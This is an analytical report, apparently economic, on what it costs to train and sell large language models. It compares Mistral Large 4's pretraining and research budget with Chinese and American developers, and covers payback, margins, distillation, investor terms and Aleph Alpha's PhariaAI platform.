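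Thirty trillion tokens is twice the top of the range estimated for leading models in 2025. That seems reasonable for a late-2026 model that covers more than 160 languages, but Mistral may have used more or less. Nvidia rates its Blackwell chips at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the example assumes 40% of their top speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, assumes 15–35% for pretraining on an older Nvidia chip, so 40% is somewhat optimistic. The example's price is a little above the 2025 rental range of $2–3.50 because Blackwell chips are newer and faster. Mistral used its own data centres, so it paid for hardware and electricity instead of rent.

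Changing the assumptions changes the cost about tenfold:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 15 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens | 45 trillion tokens |
| Useful operations per second | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Price per chip-hour | $3 | $4 | $5 |
| Chip-hours | 1.2 million | 2.45 million | 7.35 million |
| Time on 3,800 chips | 13 days | 27 days | 81 days |
| Cost | $4 million | $10 million | $37 million |

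Even the high figure is small for a company that raised €3 billion in September 2026. The cost is low mainly because Large 4 is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts, only a few of which process any given token. If it used all of its trillion parameters for every token, training it on the same text would cost 20 times as much, or $200 million.

### What DeepSeek's $6 million left out

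The best-known training cost in the industry, DeepSeek's $5.6 million for its V3 model, covers a single run. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the run had taken 2.8 million chip-hours, at an assumed $2 each. The figure became famous the next month, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and investors sold shares in chip makers for fear that AI would need far fewer chips.

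The number was plausible for what it measured. DeepSeek trained V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in 2.8 million chip-hours, the chips had to run at a third of their top speed, which is within Denain and Wu's range.

But DeepSeek said in the same report that the sum excluded earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, data and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek priced the chips by the hour, but a company that owns a cluster pays for it all year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls many claims about R1's low cost overstated. People had quoted the cost of one run as if it were the cost of catching up with OpenAI.

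### From one run to a year of development

Denain and Wu estimated what share of three developers' spending on research computing went into the final training runs of models they released. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Developer | Period | Research computing | Share for final runs |
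|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Most of the rest pays for experiments. Developers test changes on small models first, because a mistake in a large run can waste weeks on thousands of chips. Some ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so developers need larger tests too. They also use chips to generate training text and to train models they never release. The shares are rough, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models. Still, the companies all spent more than three-quarters of their budgets on something other than the final runs, even though their budgets differed widely.

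The cost of reinforcement learning is hard to estimate by counting operations. Mistral's software had Large 4 attempt tens of thousands of tasks at once. Deutscher reports that this produced 33 billion tokens a day, and that Mistral trained the model on just under half of them. Three weeks at that rate would take only about 2% as many operations as pretraining. But chips often sit idle while the model waits for a program to run or a test to finish, and generating text uses them much less efficiently than processing it. If the work occupied all 3,800 chips for the three weeks between the preview and the final version, it cost $7.7 million, nearly as much as pretraining.

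Good researchers are also expensive. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Developers also pay specialists to write and mark the tasks that models train on. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* records that Mercor, which finds such specialists for AI labs, reached a valuation of $10 billion in October 2025.

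A rough annual budget for a developer that releases one model like Large 4 each year might look like this:

| Item | Cost per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | $10 million | The middle estimate above |
| Reinforcement learning | $8 million | 3,800 chips for three weeks |
| Experiments, failed runs and unreleased models | $60–165 million | Final runs take 10–23% of research computing |
| Research staff | $50 million | 200 people at $250,000 each (assumed) |
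| Data and training tasks | $20 million | Assumed |
| Total | About $150–250 million | |

The largest item is the least certain, because we estimated it by applying other companies' proportions to Mistral. Even at the bottom of the range, the final pretraining run is less than a tenth of the total. At this rate, Aleph Alpha's €110 million of equity would have lasted less than a year. Given the money he had, Andrulis was probably right to stop competing on large models, whatever one thinks of his reasons.

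The developer then has to train a replacement. Mistral replaced Large 3 after eleven months. The company's data, software and experience carried over to the next model, so matching Large 3's quality should have cost less, but by then customers expected a better model.

This budget also leaves out inference. Customers pay for inference, but it occupies chips that the developer could otherwise use for research. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and research in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

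### What the leading labs spend

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times the $16.3 billion that Stanford HAI gives for 2025. Mistral's €3 billion would cover less than four weeks of that spending. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025 and has committed to far more in the coming years through $630 billion of contracts. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth as much as Anthropic in 2025. They are among the smaller Chinese developers, while companies like Alibaba and Tencent can pay for models with profits from much larger businesses.

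The cost of a final training run is a poor measure of how quickly spending on model development is growing. OpenAI used less computing for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing once experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If half of the $50 billion for 2026 goes to research and a tenth of that half to final runs, those runs will use about $2.5 billion of computing in total, over 100 times the $18 million estimated for Large 4's pretraining and reinforcement learning.

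Mistral raised $830 million from banks for a data centre near Paris that was to add 13,800 chips and 44 megawatts of power, according to CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs*. Those chips could pretrain another Large 4 in just over a week, so Mistral has more than enough computing power for a single run. But it lacks the capacity to test hundreds of ideas and train several large models at the same time. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 43 times as much as the Paris site.

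European developers also have much less investment to draw on. Stanford HAI reports that private investors put $163.6 billion into generative AI companies in the United States in 2025 and $3.2 billion into European ones, a ratio of 51 to 1. A few huge deals make up much of the American total, but the ratio would still be almost 39 to 1 without OpenAI's $40 billion round. The gap is narrower for AI of all kinds, at $285.9 billion to $20.9 billion, so investors in Europe evidently prefer other kinds of AI company. Mistral's latest round was about as large as Europe's entire generative AI total for 2025, so the 2026 figure should be higher.

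China's figure in the same data is $1.5 billion, less than half of Europe's. The data cover private financing rounds, so they leave out what Alibaba spends from its own profits and what the Chinese state invests. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that state-run funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investment is therefore a fair measure of what European start-ups can raise compared with American ones, but not of what their Chinese competitors can spend.

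### Where Mistral Large 4 stands

Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each make up a quarter of the score. Mistral's Large 4 scored 26 in late November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page. On a slightly earlier version of the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 46 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 33. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scores 57 at its highest setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

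The table adds what pretraining would cost for each open-weight model on the same assumptions as in the example.

| Model | Country | Weights | Active parameters | Estimated pretraining cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | Closed | Unknown | Unknown | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Open | 104 billion | $21 million | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | Open | 16 billion | $3 million | 33 |
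| Mistral Large 4 | France | Open | 49 billion | $10 million | 26 |

The best European model is 20 points behind the best Chinese one and at least 31 behind the best American one. Artificial Analysis often revises the index, so a difference of one or two points means little, and scores from different periods may not be comparable. In June, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on an older version of the index.

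Large 4 was still a big improvement for Mistral, whose Medium 3.5 scores only 5 on the index. The extra three weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's index score only from 25 to 26, although its Terminal-Bench result rose by 13 percentage points. Terminal-Bench makes up 10% of the index, so that gain alone could explain the whole rise. The final version costs $2.06 per task on the index, down from $4.21.

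The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) breaks the score down by category. In data from 2 November, Large 4 gets 40.6 for knowledge work but only 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science, which is more encouraging for a ministry than for a software company. Raschka also notes that the index consists mainly of English text, so it is a poor guide to how well a model handles Finnish or Slovak.

Mistral's own comparisons are more favorable. In a blind test of coding quality, human reviewers gave the preview 3.74 out of 5. Only Claude Opus 5 scored higher, at 4.22, while Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 3.59. Mistral also reports the highest score of any model, 82%, on a test of reproducing a real security flaw and then fixing it. Several leading closed models score near zero on that test because they refuse to do it. Large 4 therefore has an advantage for security teams that need this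 work done, but its higher score doesn't mean it is more skilled than the models that refuse.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary with the tests used. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* finds four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the usual range at six to eighteen months. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can't train models on their questions.

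These lags are all for the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, which uses a separate index, the four highest-scoring models all come from Chinese developers. Large 4 must be further behind the frontier than those four are.

### Whether efficiency can close the gap

The think tank Bruegel expects followers to catch up cheaply as computing becomes more efficient. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that leaders can use the same efficiencies. Suppose a leader has ten times as much computing as a follower. If a new method makes everyone's computing three times as efficient, both get better models, but the gap is still tenfold. The follower narrows the gap only with methods that help it more than they help the leader.

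Inventing better methods is unlikely to make up for a small computing budget. A small budget may push researchers to take risks on ideas that save computing, and DeepSeek has come up with several good ones. But testing ideas also takes computing, and some inventions are more useful to companies that have more of it. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saves a larger share of the computing as training runs grow.

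Copying helps somewhat more. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less computing. But after working out how to copy a model, a follower still needs perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their weights and methods. Copying doesn't remove the need for experiments either, since MiniMax and Z.ai still used most of their research computing on things other than final training runs.

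Distillation is the best option for a company trying to catch up with the leading models. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs, scored 94.3% on a test of competition mathematics, against R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 71.5%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% in mathematics but 33.8% in science. Distillation therefore transfers some skills much more cheaply than others, and a company that needs only a skill that transfers cheaply can save a lot.

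Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. A follower probably still needs to do its own reinforcement learning, because models learn to reason in many different settings largely by trial and error. The leaders could also limit their strongest models to internal use or selected customers, which would prevent followers from distilling them.

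This seems right about the frontier, but the scores suggest that Europe could do much better without OpenAI's budget. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats Mistral Large 4 by seven points with a third of the active parameters. It may have been trained on more text or learned from a larger DeepSeek model, so its full cost could be well above the $3 million in the table. Even so, Mistral can't be behind the Chinese developers simply because it chose too small a model. Spending more on final training runs alone would probably not close the gap.

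Some of the Chinese advantage may come from methods that a European company would hesitate to use. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and says that MiniMax alone extracted more than 13 million exchanges. A developer that sells to European governments would risk its reputation, and possibly a lawsuit, by doing the same. It could instead distil Chinese open-weight models cheaply where their licences allow. Mistral could start from Moonshot's model, which scores 46, but would have to wait for Moonshot to publish the next one.

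## Whether a model can earn back its cost

Suppose a European developer spends €300 million on a new model, slightly more than the $150–250 million a year estimated for a company like Mistral, and replaces it after twelve months. If its gross margin is 50%, it keeps half of its revenue after paying to serve customers, so it needs €600 million of revenue in that year to recover the €300 million. Aleph Alpha had about €20 million of annual recurring revenue when Jonas Andrulis said that a European model was not enough of a business.

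### The payback calculation

Sales of a model tend to fall as rivals release better ones, so the developer has to start well above its average for the year. If sales halve every h years, the total over a life of T years is

total revenue = R₀ × (h ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

where R₀ is the annual rate of sales at launch. The model pays for itself if the gross margin m times this total is at least the cost F. This is the earlier condition, (p − c) × U ≥ F, in euros instead of tokens. With sales halving every six months:

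1. h ÷ ln 2 is 0.5 ÷ 0.693, or 0.721.
2. 1 − 2^(−2) is 0.75, so total revenue is 0.541 × R₀.
3. For that to equal €600 million, R₀ must be €1.11 billion a year.

The developer would take in €400 million in the first six months and €200 million in the next six. The table gives the starting rate for other margins and lifetimes, assuming the cost is the same and revenue still halves every six months.

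| Gross margin | Revenue needed | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €1.5 billion | €4.2 billion | €2.8 billion | €2.2 billion |
| 30% | €1.0 billion | €2.8 billion | €1.8 billion | €1.5 billion |
| 50% | €0.6 billion | €1.7 billion | €1.1 billion | €0.9 billion |
| 70% | €0.4 billion | €1.2 billion | €0.8 billion | €0.6 billion |

Keeping the model on sale for a second year lowers the starting rate by only a fifth, because most customers have left by then. Raising the margin from 50% to 70% lowers it more.

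Aleph Alpha's recurring revenue from everything it sold was about €20 million a year, one fifty-fifth of the €1.1 billion. On the same assumptions, sales starting at that level could earn back the cost of a €5.4 million model. That is roughly half the estimated computing cost of pretraining Mistral Large 4.

### How long a model goes on selling

The best evidence on lifetimes comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use models from nearly every developer and switch between them by changing one line of code. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) covers 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. The typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Developers announced a version's retirement after a median of eleven months and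 stopped serving it after a median of sixteen. Mistral also announced Large 3's retirement after eleven months.

Newer models from other companies caused most of the decline, taking about four-fifths of the lost share. A leading model faced a comparable new rival more than once every two weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4o rose to 18% of revenue on the marketplace but had fallen below 1% a year after launch.

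The market was growing about twelvefold a year, so a version could lose market share without losing sales. The median frontier version still on sale after a year was earning only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than that of the largest developers. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the market had grown only as fast as those developers, a version's sales would have fallen by 67–78%. The payback calculation assumes that sales halve every six months, a fall of 75% over a year, which looks reasonable for a developer that keeps pace with the leaders' growth. If the market did not grow at all, sales would halve every twelve weeks, and the developer would need initial sales of €1.9 billion a year to earn back the model's cost.

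Models keep their share much longer in some uses than in others. In programming, a frontier version's share halved in nine weeks. In role-play that took seven months, and in translation the share did not decline. This is encouraging for DeepL and for other European developers that pick a task where last year's model is good enough. Large companies with negotiated contracts, which don't buy through OpenRouter, probably switch more slowly too.

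The payback calculation is also too pessimistic in one respect, because some of the €300 million buys knowledge that the developer can use in its next model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this knowledge loses 40–50% of its value a year, far less than a model version does. If half the money went on such knowledge, the developer would still have knowledge worth about €80 million after a year, and sales would need to start at only €0.8 billion. Nobody outside the companies knows the real proportion, and the knowledge is worth little to a developer that can't afford to train again.

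### Falling prices

According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price of a given level of performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The rate depends heavily on the task. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year, and that the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900 across six tests. The fastest declines were the most recent, so they may not last.

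Using newer data, Zhang and colleagues find that prices fall more slowly, by 71% a year, or a factor of about 3.4. Epoch AI looks for the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhang and colleagues weight models by how much customers use them. The slower rate is therefore closer to what buyers experience, since few switch to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, sorts models into price tiers and finds even slower declines, with prices halving every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones.

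The calculation already includes falling sales, so adding a falling price would be double counting. Developers seldom change the price of a model already on sale. They did so in only 3.5% of the weeks in the OpenRouter data, and the prices of heavily used models rose as often as they fell. Customers get the lower price by moving to a newer model. The price decline matters when the developer plans a successor. A year later, the same capability sells for 29% of its earlier price, so the developer has to offer a better model or sell 3.4 times as much to earn the same revenue.

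Serving a model also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that falling prices for open-weight models mostly reflect technical improvements rather than thinner margins. A developer that keeps up with those improvements can therefore cut its price and still keep 50 cents of each euro. But each token then contributes less towards the cost of training, which does not fall at the same rate.

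### How easily customers switch

Customers were slow to take up cheaper models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter at an average of $1.86 per million, according to data cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Open models cost $0.23 per million and performed about 90% as well. By July 2026, though, closed models from the four leading American labs had 23% of the traffic.

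Those labs may have lost much less revenue than traffic. If 2025 prices still held and everyone else charged the open-model price, their 23% of the tokens would bring in about 70% of the revenue. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes a similar split, with OpenAI and Anthropic serving the more valuable work and DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral selling large volumes cheaply. Mistral's customers on OpenRouter are therefore the ones most likely to consider a Chinese model.

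A second-rank developer can't easily solve this problem by cutting prices. *State of AI* finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. That comparison understates the effect of price, because expensive models are often better. Zhang and colleagues adjust for capability and find about 7% more usage, though they warn that the true effect could be larger. Even at 7%, a 10% price cut reduces revenue by almost 4%. Capability matters far more than price, since a model one standard deviation better than another gets about nine times the other's share.

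Businesses have been loyal to Anthropic so far. The company reports a net revenue retention of about 900% (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), which means that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much in total. This shows that they like the product, but not that they would find it hard to leave, because Anthropic kept releasing better models during that year. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of economic research, predicts that profits will shift from tokens to whatever makes leaving inconvenient, such as the programming interface and a system's memory of past work. If so, a developer may have to sell more than a model to keep its customers, as Andrulis thought.

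### Gross margins reported for 2025 and 2026

The 50% in the example is higher than most model makers have reported.

| Company | Period | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | 33% |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | 42%, after training as well as inference |
| Z.ai | January–June 2026 | 26% |
| MiniMax | January–June 2026 | 18% |

Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* puts OpenAI's 2024 margin at 40%. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic took in $1.72 for each dollar of computing, down from $2.08 a quarter earlier. Anthropic's margin on inference alone must be higher, and *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* cites an estimate of more than 70% for its model Claude Opus 4.7.

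The two Chinese companies are better comparisons for a European developer because each spends roughly twice the example's €300 million a year on research, still far less than OpenAI or Anthropic. *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* (卜) reports that MiniMax spent $297 million on research and development in the first half of 2026 and made a gross profit of $20.8 million, equal to 7% of that spending. *智谱 2026 年上半年归母亏损 20.71 亿元* (杨, 2026) gives Z.ai's gross profit for the same period as 252 million yuan, or 12% of the 2.13 billion yuan it spent on research.

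Both companies are growing very fast, and this year's research should produce revenue next year. MiniMax's sales nearly quadrupled in a year, and its founder, Yan Junjie, said annual recurring revenue had passed $800 million by August, as Beijing Business Today's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026) reports. That is not far below the €1.1 billion in the example. But at an 18% margin, $800 million leaves $143 million, and MiniMax is spending almost $600 million a year on research, so its margin is now a bigger problem than a lack of customers.

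Z.ai's margin was 50% a year earlier, when it earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines. By 2026 it earned 86% of its revenue from its cloud platform, where it mainly sold access by the token. The change brought enormous growth but halved the margin.

### Competing with a free model

An open-weight model limits the price of every model that is no better, because a hosting company can download it and sell access without having to recover the cost of training. Suppose serving a million tokens costs 30 cents and a developer charges 60. A host with an equally good open-weight model can charge 35 cents at a small profit. If the developer matches that price, its margin drops to 14%, and its sales must start at €3.9 billion a year to recover the €300 million cost of its model. If customers will pay a quarter more for a European model, the developer can charge 44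 cents, and the sales it needs at the start fall to €1.8 billion a year.

Actual prices vary widely. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* compares DeepSeek's $0.43 per million input tokens with $5 for Opus 4.7. Dubach finds that a small Qwen model priced at $0.10 matches Claude Sonnet 4.5, priced at $3, on some tests. Mistral charges $0.70 for Large 4, which is much closer to DeepSeek's price than to Anthropic's. But open models are not always cheap. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 costs about twice as much as Large 4 on Mistral's price list.

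The licences are often generous. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was nearly as permissive, but it required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million of monthly revenue to display the model's name. Mistral's stricter licence prevents other hosts from undercutting it with Large 4, but they can still do so with a DeepSeek model.

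Free models seem to take customers from closed ones more than they lower posted prices. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 at about a tenth of what established developers charged, and Zhang and colleagues found that those developers' posted prices barely moved. Competition can still lower the price of the next model. Bloomberg, cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), reported that OpenAI recovered some of its lost momentum in 2026 partly through "aggressive price cuts".

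One good reply to this gloomy picture is that some buyers refuse to use Chinese models. A defence ministry may worry about hidden behaviour that its tests would miss, and a bank may not want to explain the choice to its regulator. The objection is weaker for downloaded weights than for a Chinese company's own service. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over its handling of users' data, but a model running on a European server doesn't have to send anything to China. Ecosia was content with that arrangement. A €300 million model would need many buyers who still object, and those buyers can also choose American models.

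The other reply is that giving away a model can bring in customers for paid services. A company can try the weights for free, build something with them, and then pay the developer to run or adapt the model. Z.ai publishes weights, and its revenue from selling access still grew more than 27-fold in a year.

Running a free model well is also harder than it looks. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on competing hosts. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price did not reliably predict the quality of the answers. One host's version of a model performed almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. A customer who has run into this might well pay extra for the developer's own service. But developers that rely on such customers make their money from the service, and the model is partly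 an advertisement for it.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, makes it harder still for the stronger model's developer to recover its costs. In practice the follower

1. writes a large number of questions or tasks
2. has the stronger model answer them
3. discards answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run
4. trains its own model to predict the remaining answers, token by token.

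The follower learns the most expensive lessons for less money because it no longer has to discover good answers by trial and error. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each cost $125,000. The 13 million exchanges that Anthropic says MiniMax extracted would have cost about $1.6 million at the same length and price. The follower still has to pay for its own base model, computing and staff.

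With open weights, a follower can learn more from each answer. A closed model usually returns only the generated text, but someone who has the weights can see the probability of every possible next token. Those probabilities show which other words were nearly as likely, and training on them usually takes fewer examples. Chinese developers can use this method on Large 4, and Mistral can use it on their models.

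Distillation could lower the cost of the €300 million developer's next model to, say, €200 million, so that sales would need to start at only €740 million a year to earn it back. But if distillation also lets competitors copy the model's best features sooner, and sales halve every four months instead of six, the required starting rate goes back up to about €950 million.

Customers benefit from this competition even when developers can't recover their costs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the profit rivals lose to a better model is three-quarters of the benefit that buyers get without paying for it. Holding rivals' strategies fixed, they conclude that companies invest less in better models than would be best for society. This supports the case for public funding, but shareholders don't receive the benefit that goes to buyers.

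### OpenAI, Anthropic and the claim about technology giants

Andrulis thought that a start-up could not make money on models because Google and Microsoft didn't need to. His argument relies on cross-subsidy, in which a company sells one product at a loss and covers it with profits from another. Outsiders can't check this directly because Google and Microsoft don't publish separate profits for their models. OpenAI and Anthropic offer an indirect test because they had no older business to support them, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers using tokens.

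| | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |
| OpenAI, April–June 2026 | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion loss |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion loss |

The gap is slightly wider than it looks, because OpenAI's figures leave out staff pay in shares. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元* (2026) puts this at $2.6 billion for the latest quarter. The companies' revenues are also not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

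Anthropic comes close to showing that a company can support itself on revenue from its models. It made an operating profit in the second quarter, even after the cost of training new models. Its third-quarter loss included $5 billion for computing rented at short notice, which costs more than computing under long contracts, and a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Its net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months is a poor measure of the business, since AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of it to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements. Sacra reports that the company's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the same period.

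Anthropic still depends on growth. It has committed to spending $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next twelve months, while four quarters like the last one would bring in $68 billion. It also relies on the companies Andrulis was worried about. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it. Those companies earn money when customers buy Claude, so they have a reason not to drive the price of models to zero.

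OpenAI is closer to what Andrulis worried about, except that investors cover its losses instead of an older business. It loses $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, excluding share-based pay. The source of the subsidy makes little difference to a small rival trying to match OpenAI's prices.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that annual losses can hide profitable models. In his example, a model costs $100 million and earns $200 million after serving costs the next year, while the developer spends $1 billion on its successor. The company reports a loss of $800 million that year, but Dubach quotes Amodei as saying that if every model were a company, the first model would be profitable.

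*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) tests this idea on GPT-5. OpenAI took in about $6 billion during the model's four months as its flagship and spent about $4 billion on inference, leaving $2 billion. It had spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before the launch. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to repay the research, but OpenAI replaced it after four, so it probably did not earn back its cost, even with hundreds of millions of users. This estimate is rough because the revenue includes OpenAI's other products and some of the research will help later models.

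Anthropic's results in 2026 are more favourable to Amodei. A company whose revenue covers both its current models and the development of the next ones must be earning far more from the current models than they cost to serve. Reaching that point took Anthropic a long time and a great deal of investors' money. In 2024 it spent $1.94 on computing for each dollar of revenue, according to Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt*. Anyone applying the payback formula that year would have concluded that the company could never recover its costs. Aleph Alpha, with about €110 million of equity, gave up competing on large models the same year.

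Andrulis was probably right about companies in Aleph Alpha's position, though he was wrong if he meant that nobody without another business could make money from models. The profits have gone to a leader that could fund years of losses, while MiniMax and Z.ai are still far from covering their research costs despite good models and fast-growing sales.

### Who gets paid when a developer is sold

Andrulis had another warning for Mistral, which was raising far more equity than Aleph Alpha. He told the Sifted Summit that a founder could find a working business too late and by then "have a billion in liquidation preferences". A liquidation preference entitles an investor to get its money back from a sale of the company before ordinary shareholders receive anything. The investor can usually take its percentage of the sale price instead, and will do so whenever that is worth more.

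Suppose investors put €1 billion into a company for a 40% stake, and the company then sells for €1.2 billion. Their 40% would be worth €480 million, so they use their liquidation preference to take €1 billion. The founders and staff, who own the other 60%, share €200 million instead of €720 million.

| Sale price | Investors receive | Founders and staff receive |
|---|---|---|
| €0.8 billion | €0.8 billion | Nothing |
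| €1.2 billion | €1.0 billion | €0.2 billion |
| €2.5 billion | €1.0 billion | €1.5 billion |
| €5.0 billion | €2.0 billion | €3.0 billion |

Founders and staff get nothing from a sale at €1 billion or less. Between €1 billion and €2.5 billion, they get every euro above the first billion, and above €2.5 billion the preference has no effect. Some investors negotiate harsher terms that let them take their money back and then share in the rest. In the €1.2 billion sale, those terms would give investors another €80 million and leave €120 million for founders and staff.

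A liquidation preference can harm the company long before a sale. An engineer whose shares will probably be worth nothing has little reason to turn down an offer from OpenAI. The founders may refuse a sensible sale at €1 billion and gamble on another expensive model, because they lose nothing more if it fails. A developer whose models don't pay for themselves is especially at risk because it has to keep raising money, and each round usually adds to the preferences.

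Mistral has not published the terms of its funding rounds. Its rounds of €385 million, €600 million, €1.7 billion and €3 billion total about €5.7 billion, and if they all carried ordinary liquidation preferences, investors would be entitled to that amount before founders and staff received anything. This hardly matters at the current valuation of €21 billion, but if the company had to sell for €5 billion after a failed model, its founders and staff could be left with nothing. Aleph Alpha's 2023 round included little equity, which gave it less to spend on models but left fewer investors to be repaid before Andrulis and his colleagues when Cohere came to buy the company.

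## How enterprise platforms work and what they earn

In July 2024, about six weeks before Jonas Andrulis told Bergen that a European model was not enough, Aleph Alpha (2024) announced that it had evolved from a provider of language models into "a full-service provider of a product stack". The announcement coincided with Baden-Württemberg's launch of a new version of F13, its AI assistant for civil servants. In August, Aleph Alpha released PhariaAI, a platform that performs many steps between a user's question and the answer. The model handles only some of them.

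### One question about a case file

Suppose an official in a building authority wants to know whether the applicant for a warehouse extension has submitted a fire safety report. The file is 400 pages long. She types her question into PhariaAssistant, the chat program in the PhariaAI suite.

By then the employee has already logged in. PhariaAI has a built-in login service and can also work with the employer's own, according to Aleph Alpha's *Shared responsibility model*, so staff can sign in once for all their programs. Logging in gives her an access token, a digital pass unrelated to the tokens of text a model reads. Administrators use PhariaOS, the part of the suite that manages users, models and hardware, to set what each person may do.

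Her question goes to PhariaEngine, which does the orchestration. The engine runs a "Skill", a small program that a developer has written for one task, such as answering questions from files. According to Aleph Alpha's *Core Concepts*, the Skill calls the engine for each search, document or model answer it needs, and the engine authenticates every call with the official's pass. Developers therefore don't have to write new security checks for every Skill, which would be easy to get wrong.

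The Skill first has to find the right pages. Platforms usually search for the best excerpts and send the model only those, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. At Mistral Large 4's price, ten 500-token excerpts cost about a third of a cent in total, while sending the whole 400-page file, about 200,000 tokens, would cost 14 cents a question. Searching also helps because the official may not know which file to look in.

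PhariaSearch, the search component, keeps files in collections and indexes them, as Aleph Alpha's *Creating collections of files* explains. A traditional index matches words, but PhariaEngine also offers vector search, which matches meanings. A small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The platform does the same with the question and typically scores each passage by

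similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

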